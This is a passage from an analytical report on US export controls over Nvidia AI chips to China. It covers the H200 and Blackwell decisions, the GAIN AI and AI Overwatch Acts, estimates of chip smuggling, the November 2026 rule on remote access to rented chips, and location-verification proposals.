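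TPP understates the difference for some work. Blackwell chips have circuits for 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips lack, but TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so a 4-bit operation counts half as much as an 8-bit one. A B200 can do about 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, while the H200's best rate in any format is 1,979 trillion. If a model runs as well on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, the B200 is therefore about 4.5 times as fast at the arithmetic. Many trained models run almost as well on 4-bit numbers, but training a model in them is harder.

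The last row of the table may matter as much as the others. DeepSeek's engineers spent much of their effort on traffic that crossed the slow network between eight-chip servers. In a Blackwell rack, 72 chips share Nvidia's own links, at 900 gigabytes a second in each direction, so most of that traffic would not need to cross the slow network.

A buyer with enough money can make up for some of this by buying more H200s. It takes 2.3 H200s to match one B200's TPP, and together they draw about 1,600 watts, compared with the B200's 1,000. For a company that could buy H200s freely, losing Blackwell would mostly raise costs. But both governments limit the number of H200s that Chinese companies can buy, so a slower chip also leaves those companies with less total computing power.

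BIS controls chips by performance, so its restrictions don't cover every chip in Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In 2025 Nvidia offered Chinese customers the RTX Pro 6000D, a Blackwell graphics card slow enough not to need an export licence. Washington withholds the Blackwell data-centre models.

### Half a Blackwell

Nvidia first tried to sell China a cut-down version of Blackwell, as it had with Hopper. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Nvidia was working on a chip called the B30A. The B300, the later and faster Blackwell model, joins two large pieces of silicon in one package. The B30A would have had one, with about half the computing power. Earlier that month, Trump had said he might allow a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30 to 50 per cent.

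The B300 does about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, so half of one would have had this TPP:

15,000 × 4 ÷ 2 = 30,000

That is nearly 13 times the H20's. Halving the chip was also a weak restriction, because two B30As would have contained about the same silicon and memory as one B300. A customer who replaced one H100 with seven H20s, by contrast, had to pay for seven full-size processors. If Nvidia had charged half the B300's price for each B30A, a Chinese buyer could have ordered twice as many and lost little besides the very fast connection between the two halves.

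Before meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October 2025, Trump said he expected to discuss Blackwell, but he said afterwards that they had not. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that senior advisers, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, had urged him not to offer it. Within days *The Information* reported that the White House had told other agencies it would not allow the B30A, and Huang said Nvidia was having no active discussions about selling Blackwell to China.

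A month later Trump approved the H200, which belonged to an older generation but was in some respects just as good as the B30A that Washington had refused. Most of the B30A's lead in TPP came from 4-bit arithmetic. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, it would have been only about a quarter faster than the H200, and its memory would have been slower, at 4 terabytes a second against 4.8. The B30A would still have been cheaper to run and much better for 4-bit models.

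The January 2026 rule then excluded the B30A, both because the chip's TPP is above the limit of 21,000 and because no American customer had ever bought one.

### Two or three years

Trump's public statements about the full-strength chips have been firmer. He told CBS in early November 2025 that only the United States would have the most advanced chips. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg wrote in December 2026 that he had repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell and Rubin from China. But in November 2026 he reportedly suggested that Blackwell might be sold to China in two or three years. A year earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had suggested that sales might be possible after a shorter wait, once Nvidia had better chips to sell in the United States.

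This amounts to a moving limit, under which China may always buy American chips, but only old ones. The limit is stricter the longer China has to wait. American customers began to receive the H200 in the spring of 2024, and BIS opened the route to China in January 2026, about 21 months later. Applying the same wait to Blackwell, which Nvidia began delivering late in 2024, gives a date to compare with Trump's timetable.

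| | First deliveries | Open to China | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | spring 2024 | January 2026 | 21 months |
| Blackwell, at the H200's lag | late 2024 | about September 2026 | 21 months |
| Blackwell, on Trump's timetable | late 2024 | late 2028 to late 2029 | 4 to 5 years |
| Rubin, at that longer lag | 2026 | 2030 or 2031 | 4 to 5 years |

If BIS had treated Blackwell as it treated the H200, it would already have been considering Blackwell licences when Trump spoke. His remark sounds like a concession, but following it would more than double the wait.

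A rough formula can estimate how the lag affects performance. If the best chip gets faster by a factor g each year, a chip sold L years late has 1/g^L of the speed of the newest one. TPP rose from 15,800 for the H100 in 2022 to about 140,000 for Rubin in 2026, which makes g about 1.7. A lag of 21 months would then leave a Chinese buyer with chips about 40 per cent as fast as the best. Just over two more years, for a lag of four years, would reduce that to 12 per cent, and a lag of five years would reduce it to 7 per cent. Real chips improve in jumps, and a good part of the growth in TPP came from shorter number formats, so the gap in 16-bit work would be smaller.

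A moving limit would keep Chinese developers behind while still letting them get better chips every year. At 12 per cent of the speed, about eight old chips would match one new one on paper, so a long lag would keep total computing power down only if the number of chips were also capped.

The limit is also a poor way to create dependence. Under Trump's timetable, a Chinese company choosing its suppliers in 2026 would have to do without Blackwell until at least 2028, long enough to justify moving some of its software to domestic chips. If those chips improve faster than Washington expects, nobody in China may want a four-year-old Blackwell by then. Trump may have been thinking more about diplomacy than chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the new American curbs among the strains on the two countries' truce, and Trump could promise later sales without giving anything up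 now.

### First refusal for American buyers

The best-known attempt at a rule putting US buyers first was the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence), sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets military policy.

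The Act centred on a right of first refusal, which gives its holder the chance to buy something before the owner may sell it to anyone else. A chipmaker applying to export advanced chips to a country of concern would have had to certify that it had offered them to American buyers first, had no backlog of American orders, and was not giving the foreign customer better terms. Suppose Tencent wanted 10,000 chips and an American cloud company was willing to take 6,000 of them. Nvidia could then have sold Tencent at most 4,000, and would still have needed an export licence.

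Lawfare explained that the bill would have required chipmakers to put domestic customers ahead of those in China and other countries of concern. Some reports described this as priority over all foreign buyers, but a German or Emirati order could still have gone ahead of an American one.

Giving American buyers first refusal would also not have limited exports of a chip made specially for China. No American company would have wanted an H20, so Nvidia could have offered the chips to all of them and still exported every chip. The backlog condition would have restricted exports more, at least if officials counted American orders for better chips made in the same factories. BIS took roughly that approach in the supply conditions of the H200 rule.

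### Was there a shortage?

Nvidia mainly objected that the bill addressed a nonexistent problem. The company said in September 2025 that it never deprived American customers in order to serve the rest of the world. It also denied being sold out of Hopper chips, saying that its cloud partners had rented out all their H100s and H200s but that Nvidia could fill new orders for those chips without delay.

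That distinction is fair, since fully rented cloud capacity doesn't prove a shortage of chips, but it was harder to maintain for Blackwell. In November Huang himself announced that Blackwell sales were "off the charts" and that cloud processors were sold out. Amazon and Microsoft, both very large buyers of Nvidia's chips, reportedly supported the bill. They had an obvious interest in getting priority, but companies rarely lobby for priority unless supply is short.

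Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a shortage. Nvidia could end any queue by raising its prices until some buyers gave up. It prefers to charge less and decide who gets the chips, which keeps customers loyal and gives it considerable power over them. The bill would have taken away some of Nvidia's freedom to choose among buyers.

Nvidia's claim that there was no shortage also weakens its case against the bill. If there was no backlog, the company could have truthfully made the certifications and kept exporting, with some paperwork and delay. The bill would have seriously restricted sales only if American customers were waiting.

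Nvidia could still object that the rule would make it look unreliable abroad. Huang told reporters in December 2025 that the GAIN AI Act was "even more detrimental to the United States than the AI Diffusion Act", according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. That comparison is hard to defend because the Diffusion Rule would have restricted sales to well over 100 countries, while the GAIN AI Act covered a handful.

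He had just met Trump to argue against it, and lawmakers left it out of the final defence bill soon afterwards. Eastland says Nvidia led the lobbying and the White House backed it. But the January rule on the H200 brought back much of what Nvidia had fought. Senator Jim Banks' office claimed in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the rule had adopted his bill's "core principles". Because the rule is a regulation, BIS can repeal it without asking Congress.

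### Huang before the Senate

Huang returned to the subject when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. One principle in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), is that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country.

Banks asked Huang how he could say so after opposing the GAIN AI Act. Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the bill, and reminded Huang that he had called it detrimental. According to Eastland, Huang replied that he did not recall the remark and did not know the details of the bill. His answer is surprising because he had discussed the bill with the president and criticised it in front of reporters.

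But Huang had not changed his stated principle. On the same visit to Washington in December 2025, he said American companies should have "the best and the most and first" (Fortune, 2025). He could have opposed a law requiring this without contradicting himself, for instance by arguing to Banks that American companies already place the largest orders and that a legal guarantee would only frighten other customers.

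His principle is also easy to satisfy. American companies could have "more than any other country" even if most of Nvidia's output went abroad, provided no single foreign country overtook them. The United States already had about three-quarters of the computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 list of large AI systems. On this reading, Nvidia can follow the principle without doing anything new, and the principle is compatible with another in the same testimony, that the whole world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology.

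### The AI Overwatch Act

Banks's second bill, the AI Overwatch Act, focuses more on refusing export licences than on giving US buyers priority. It began in the House, where Mast's committee approved it in January 2026. The House version treated H200-class chips separately from more powerful ones. As first proposed, it would have cancelled existing licences and refused all new ones until the administration submitted a national security strategy, Tom's Hardware reported. After that, the Commerce Department would have had to give Congress 30 days' notice of each approval.

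Banks and Warren introduced a Senate version on 30 April, and Banks announced in July that he had secured its place in the Senate's defence bill. The table compares three stages of the Senate text. The first column follows a summary by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), the second Banks's own summary, and the third Eastland's account of the version agreed in December.

| | April | July | December |
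|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the most capable chips | yes | yes, for 18 months | yes, for at least 18 months |
| Certifications before licensing weaker chips | yes | yes | not reported |
| 30 days' notice to Congress | yes | not in the summary | not reported |
| Faster exports to allies | yes | not in the summary | not reported |
| Limits on remote access | not in the summary | one of the certifications | yes |

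Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December. Eastland's sources said that the three export-control bills had changed only minimally, which suggests that most of the Senate text survives. The ban and the limits on remote access are the most likely to remain. The notice period is less certain, because Banks's summary says only that the department must certify certain facts to Congress before approving a licence. That could mean anything from a 30-day wait to a letter sent on the day of approval.

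The certifications cover mostly the same points as those in the H200 rule, but the Commerce Department must make them to Congress, whereas the H200 rule has the seller make them. Officials would then be accountable for the certifications, and would presumably check them more carefully than BIS checked the applications that all listed the risk of diversion as low.

### What the ban would change

The Act's ban would affect few sales at first, because BIS already refuses to license Blackwell for China. But it would stop the president from reversing that policy on his own, as his administration did with the H20 in 2025. A president who wanted to offer Blackwell in trade talks would first have to persuade Congress to change the law.

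That protection could expire before Trump had planned to sell the chips. If the bill became law in late December 2026, 18 months would end in June 2028, while the earliest date on his timetable is November 2028. The phrase "at least 18 months" leaves room for an extension, and how the final text provides for one may be the bill's most important detail.

Congress would probably struggle to use its review power to block a licence. In the House version, it could do so by enacting a joint resolution within the 30-day review period, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). A joint resolution needs the president's signature, and the president would presumably veto it if their own department wanted to approve the licence. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the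 Senate from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if all of them voted to override, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Congress has reviewed large arms sales in a similar way for decades and has never blocked one over a president's veto. The review would still have some value, because with 30 days' notice lawmakers could have objected to Tencent's 150,000 chips before BIS approved them.

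### The defence bill on 4 December

For months, the export-control bills were part of an amendment to the Senate's defence bill, which stalled until after the November elections. The House had passed its own defence bill without comparable provisions. Democrats then won both chambers, and Huang came under scrutiny for his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer suspected of diverting chips to China. Leaders of both parties soon backed tighter controls.

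Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle among congressional leaders. On 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang, he approved including all three bills. The other two are the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips, and the Match Act, on chipmaking machines. Both chambers still had to pass the combined bill, and the president had to sign it.

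The White House had not endorsed the three bills, but it had become involved, adding provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants its military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 per cent. That looks low after Scott's approval, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. In 2025, however, the GAIN AI Act passed the Senate but was dropped during the final negotiations. The 2026 bills have already got through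 most of those negotiations.

### What the industry says

Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that trade groups for the chip and AI industries lobbied against the package, with Anthropic a notable exception. The groups argued that the bills would stifle innovation and hand the lead in AI to competitors. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, wrote to congressional leaders in September, mostly about the other two bills. It warned that even the impression of growing government control over American technology would put off foreign customers.

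The industry's best argument against the AI Overwatch Act is that it would give Huawei a protected home market, a point Huang repeated to House investigators on 1 December. *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, a Business Times opinion article that welcomed the scandal's effect on Congress, called this the argument that supporters of the bills still have to answer.

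The argument is good against export controls in general but weaker against this ban. Huawei already has a market without Blackwell, and Beijing has kept out most of the H200s that Washington approved. A statute would assure Chinese chipmakers and their investors that no Blackwell could legally arrive before mid-2028, whereas today they have to allow for a sudden deal between Trump and Xi. That certainty would help them, though probably much less than the orders they are already getting.

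### How far the newest chips are reserved

Very few countries are barred from buying Blackwell chips. Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 of the chips to South Korea's government and companies at the end of October 2025, days before Trump told CBS that only the United States would have the most advanced chips. Approved buyers in the UAE face no numerical cap, and most of Europe needs no licence in practice.

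If American buyers really are short of chips, these sales should worry them more than the H200 does. Taking South Korea's chips as B200s gives

260,000 × 36,000 ≈ 9.4 billion TPP

The 579,868 H200s that BIS had approved for China by May 2026 have a combined total processing performance of about 9.2 billion. The Korean order is about as large, and it uses current production instead of an ageing model. Yet only sellers exporting to China have to show that American customers will not suffer. The April version of the AI Overwatch Act would even have sped up exports to allies by trusted American companies.

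American cloud companies own some of the Blackwells abroad. Huang's principle that America should come first does not distinguish between chips that American companies own and chips located in the United States.

American companies get most of the newest chips because they have the most money and order the earliest. No law gives them priority over a buyer in Seoul or Abu Dhabi, and neither the GAIN AI Act nor the known parts of the AI Overwatch Act would have done so. A rule that did would have to apply to sales to allies, and would revive the complaint by Microsoft's Brad Smith that the Diffusion Rule left other countries unable to count on American supply.

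Current policy bars Blackwell sales to China and a few other countries, but selling the chips almost everywhere else makes the ban harder to enforce. At the December hearing, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

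## Smuggled and rented chips: controls in third countries

A Chinese company that cannot buy controlled chips under licence may still be able to use them by buying from smugglers, ordering through a subsidiary abroad, or renting time on chips in someone else's data centre. Smuggling has always been illegal, but the law on renting, and for a time on purchases by subsidiaries, was much less clear until BIS addressed both in 2026.

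### Estimating an illegal trade

Smugglers hide their trade, so every estimate of its size is indirect. One of the best-known comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They concluded that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they relied heavily on press reports and had to judge how much the press had missed.

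The median estimate of smuggled chips is higher than the roughly 100,000 H200s that Nvidia seems to have delivered under licence in 2026, but the low end of the range is only a tenth of that number. Smuggling may therefore have supplied more chips in one year than the whole H200 policy did, or far fewer.

The *Financial Times* approached the question through the market. In July 2025 it reported, from sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after Washington stopped H20 sales. Sellers were asking up to about $489,000 for a server with eight B200s. If the whole trade had consisted of such servers, it would have come to

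1,000,000,000 ÷ 489,000 × 8 ≈ 16,000 chips

At that pace, about 65,000 B200s would arrive in a year, with the rated computing power of about 150,000 H100s. That is close to Grunewald and Fist's median, but the match may be partly luck because the newspaper's figure was a minimum and covered a different year.

Nvidia replied that data centres built from smuggled chips make no economic sense, because it supports only authorised products. Chinese repair companies partly replace that support. Reuters reported the same month that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing banned Nvidia chips, and that one handled up to 500 a month.

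The later rise in H200 prices on China's unofficial market could reflect either stronger demand or better enforcement, so it doesn't show that smuggling has declined.

Court cases give firmer evidence about a much smaller number of chips. In October 2025 Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, less than 4 per cent of the median estimate for 2024. They falsified paperwork to hide what the goods were and where they were going, and investigators traced more than $50 million in payments back to China.

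The department announced the case on 8 December 2025, the day President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. His decision did not excuse the defendants, because such sales still need a licence, but future defendants could cite it to argue that smuggling an H200 is less serious than prosecutors say.

### Subsidiaries outside China

Suppose a Chinese internet company's Singapore subsidiary orders H100s for a data centre in Malaysia. The seller needs a US licence even though the chips won't enter China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that BIS has required one since November 2023 for any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer itself is located.

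The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule accidentally put this requirement in doubt by moving it to another part of the regulations and merging it into the new worldwide licence. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new rule, exporters wondered whether the older requirement had been suspended too, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*. A seller who wanted to supply a Chinese subsidiary could argue that the text containing the requirement was no longer in force.

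That argument was weak because BIS had said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, and this one dated from 2023. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*, written about the original announcement, already stated that companies with a Chinese parent still needed licences anywhere in the world. But the confusion was real, and Holland & Knight (2026) thought the Government Accountability Office's finding against BIS had added to it.

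On 31 May 2026, more than a year after creating the uncertainty, BIS confirmed that sales to these subsidiaries had needed a licence all along. But genuine data-centre operators that otherwise followed the rules could keep using, storing and servicing chips that were already running until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Any chips that subsidiaries had obtained during the year of uncertainty could therefore mostly stay in use.

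### Renting instead of buying

The guidance dealt with Chinese companies that wanted to own chips abroad, but many were willing to rent them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips after the US restricted sales to China. Local data centres bought the chips legally and rented them to Chinese customers. The article points out that a company had little reason to smuggle chips into China if it could use them over the internet and apparently stay within the law.

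Chinese companies had good reason to think that renting chips was legal. BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. In May 2025 it warned that anyone supplying advanced chips to cloud companies should treat the training of models for Chinese customers as a sign of possible military or intelligence use. It also warned that foreign companies whose training work could support those uses might be added to the Entity List. These warnings discouraged some kinds of training but did not require a licence for renting in general.

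The scale of Chinese companies' use of chips abroad is hard to establish. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and attributed a lot of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and cooling, so three gigawatts could power about two million. That is an upper limit on Chinese use, because much of the capacity was for ordinary computing and had customers from many countries.

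Washington has some reasons to prefer that Chinese companies rent chips rather than buy them. Rented chips stay outside China, and the customer keeps writing software for Nvidia's platform. The United States can use this dependence as leverage because the owner can end the service in a day, whereas a chip sold to Alibaba in Hangzhou will keep working for years whatever Washington decides.

If a Chinese company rents a cluster for three months to train a model, it keeps the weights, and a later US ban can cut off only its access to the chips. The United States has more leverage over a service that runs models on rented chips, because the service needs them every day. A rule that reflected this difference would restrict training the most, but BIS did not write one.

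### The Megaspeed allegations

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, became the best-known example of the problem. The company had split off from a Chinese video-game business in 2023. *The New York Times* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's technology, and that US officials were investigating whether it was helping Chinese companies get around the export controls. Singapore's police were also investigating it.

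Nvidia said at the time that it had found no reason to think anyone had diverted the chips, and that its staff had visited Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed said it obeyed the law. The American government has reportedly wanted to put the company on the Entity List, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Some of the public discussion combines two allegations about Megaspeed. Moving its chips to China without a licence would have been a crime under any reading of the rules. Renting them to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia was widely thought to be legal. Nvidia's site visits could not rule out such rentals, because rented chips stay where the seller expects them to be.

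In November 2026 Jensen Huang briefly lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive over the affair, and within days the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on renting. The scandal probably affected the timing more than the content. The National Law Review (2026) called the rule "long-awaited", and a 132-page rule takes more than a week to write. BIS was apparently not its main author. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) took this odd statement as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about issuing the rule.

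### Twelve million TPP

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country in Group D:5. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. The requirement applies once their access exceeds a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, summed across all the chips involved.

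An H200 has a TPP of 15,832 before rounding, which gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A data centre could thus rent out up to 757 H200s to a Chinese company without a licence. The limit is lower for newer chips, at about 333 B200s or 85 Rubins. Two of Nvidia's standard 72-chip Rubin racks would be well over it.

The table shows how long a cluster at the threshold and larger clusters would each need for a training run of 10²⁶ operations at 40 per cent of peak speed. DeepSeek's H800s have the same arithmetic speed as the H200 but slower links, so the time in that row is optimistic.

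| Cluster | Chips | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Rental threshold | 758 | 10.5 years |
| DeepSeek-V3's cluster | 2,048 | 3.9 years |
| H200s that some Chinese internet companies each obtained in 2026 | 10,000 | 9.6 months |
| H200s that Washington approved for Alibaba | 75,000 | 39 days |
| A frontier training cluster of about 2024 | 100,000 | 29 days |

The threshold is less than 1 per cent of the frontier cluster, and developers have since built larger clusters. A company renting just under the limit could not train a frontier model, but it could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 in about five months. It could also run about fifty copies of a trillion-weight model, at fifteen chips each.

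WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The abandoned Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders would have allowed a single order more than twice as large without a licence. A low limit makes sense if BIS wants to restrict running models as well as training them, and the rule's stated purpose covers both. It also means many ordinary cloud contracts will need a licence.

Because operators might split a contract between several sites, BIS counts linked data centres together. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) quotes its definition of these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". Sites without such links count separately. The rule suits training, which needs such links, but it is a weaker limit on running models, because separate copies of a model do not need to communicate.

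The rule leaves open how to count several Chinese customers in one data centre. Suppose ten start-ups each rent 100 H200s. Together they use almost 16 million TPP, which is over the limit, but each uses less than 1.6 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the text does not clearly resolve whether the operator must add them up. On the stricter reading, a big cloud company could need a licence because it has many small Chinese customers, even if none of them could train an important model.

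### After the chips arrive

Earlier controls applied mainly when a chip was shipped or changed hands, but the new one continues to apply afterwards. If a Thai data centre buys 5,000 H200s to serve local banks and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change. BIS treats the new use as a "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export.

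Suppliers must find out about a data centre's customers, and sometimes about those customers' own customers. According to Holland & Knight, the restriction extends to a non-Chinese company that rents the computing power and uses it to train models for a Chinese company, help train them, or provide the Chinese company with finished models. If the data centre can't or won't explain how it screens its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warned companies financing data centres to check their exposure as well.

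This presumption is probably the most effective part of the rule. BIS has few inspectors abroad, but every foreign operator wants its next delivery of Nvidia chips, and Nvidia now has a legal reason to refuse an operator that doesn't answer questions. But Nvidia and the operator both profit from the sale, and the operator may know only what its customers choose to disclose.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by then is not enough. BIS normally has up to 90 days to decide an application, so even an operator that applied on the first day might not have an answer in time. The penalty for continuing without a licence is vague. Under the rule, such operators may "face future export restrictions", which could mean losing access to new chips without being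 fined for using the old ones.

BIS will judge applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial it applies to sales of Blackwells to China. In principle, a Chinese company could therefore get approval to use chips in Thailand that BIS would normally refuse to let it buy for Shenzhen. BIS has not said which arrangements it would approve. The rule will mostly serve to record who rents which chips if BIS approves many applications, and will be close to a ban if it approves hardly any. A later administration could switch between the two without amending the rule.

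The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, the software that decides which products or videos to show a user. A data centre needs no licence for computing power used only for these systems, provided that the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exception does not cover systems that generate new content. It will mostly help Chinese shopping and social media companies with large foreign audiences, such as ByteDance. BIS considers recommender systems less of a security threat, which seems fair, but the chips that rank videos can also train a language model. To check that the exception applied, an operator would have to know what its customer was running at all times, and cloud customers usually don't disclose this.

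The rule also doesn't apply to chips that stay in the United States, since it covers exports and transfers within foreign countries. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H200s in Virginia without triggering this licence requirement, though other restrictions, such as those on military uses, would still apply. Some rental business may therefore move to American data centres, where US officials have subpoena power.

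### Was renting illegal all along?

In the rule's introduction, BIS said that the 2023 control on exports "for an entity" headquartered in China had always also covered some chips delivered to someone else's data centre. On its reading, the control applied if a Chinese company was the only remote user or took more than half of the computing power. BIS advised companies that had broken the 2023 control in this way to report themselves.

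Under this reading, the rules since 2023 would cover a data centre that rented 2,500 of its 4,000 H200s to one Chinese company, but not one that rented out 40,000 of its 100,000, because that is less than half. The new threshold covers both.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past arrangements "contestable". BIS had told the industry that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that authority. Congress had not passed the bill by the time the rule came out.

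BIS could answer that the old advice concerned the cloud company selling a service, while the 2023 control concerned the supplier selling it chips. A supplier who knew that a data centre existed to serve one Chinese company could be exporting chips "for" that company even if the service was legal. This is a reasonable reading of the words, but it is less reasonable to expect companies to have inferred a 50 per cent test from them, since nobody had published one.

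The legal basis for the new control is stronger than the claim about the past, but not certain. The Export Control Reform Act defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. Giving a Chinese company control of a thousand chips fits that definition fairly well. It fits less well when the operator's customer stays the same but starts providing models to a Chinese company. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule. The rule will be hard to challenge in court, because the Act exempts BIS's decisions from the usual kind of judicial review.

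### Five countries and an American exemption

The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS says these countries have a higher than normal risk of diversion. It will judge applications case by case and, according to Steptoe, will consider how good the country's export controls are and how well its officials cooperate. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the American system.

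At least one third country was already responding. The Vanguard USA reported that Malaysia's trade minister had said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Power use helps check a company's claims about its chips, since one that claims to run 10,000 H100s should draw around 14 megawatts.

Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, don't need this licence if the supplier files a monthly report on each transaction. Amazon or Microsoft can therefore order chips for Malaysia and receive them on the usual schedule, while a Malaysian rival such as YTL has to wait for BIS's decision. A Japanese or German cloud company building in Malaysia also has to wait, although it could buy the same chips for Tokyo or Frankfurt without a licence. Customers sign up with whoever has chips available, so a delay of a few months can decide who wins a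 contract.

BIS can defend the exemption on security grounds, since American companies are easier to investigate and have more to lose if they break the rules. The exemption also gives these companies a commercial advantage, which could last because a customer who builds on Amazon's cloud will find it costly to leave. Under the rule, governments that want locally owned computing power can get American technology mainly by renting it from American companies.

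The exemption covers only the licence for the five countries, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the president has recently talked about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, though it is unclear what he intends.

Law firms describe the position of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) differently. Holland & Knight lists a new licence requirement for the UAE beside the one for the five countries, while Morrison Foerster and others mention only the five, as does the rule's own summary. The UAE requirement predates the November rule. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) exempted approved recipients in July, it kept the requirement for everyone else, partly through comments in the July rule's introduction, as Baker McKenzie explains. The November rule rewrote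 the relevant section, so Holland & Knight is probably describing the same requirement in its new place.

Little has changed for buyers in Abu Dhabi, but the general exemption for American companies in the five countries does not apply there. An American company that is not on the UAE's approved list therefore needs a licence in Abu Dhabi, though it would not need one in Kuala Lumpur.

### Checking where a chip is

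BIS's rule relies on companies to report who uses their chips. The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills bound for the defence bill, would add a technical check on where the chips are. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that controlled chips have a location-verification mechanism before they are exported. Sellers would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or that someone had tampered with the mechanism. These details may have changed in the negotiations over the defence bill.

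The method that most proposals favour doesn't need satellite positioning, which works badly inside a data centre. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, which proves which chip is answering, and sends it back. The server measures the time t that the exchange took. Signals travel through optical fibre at a speed v of about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so the chip can be no further away than

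d = v × t ÷ 2

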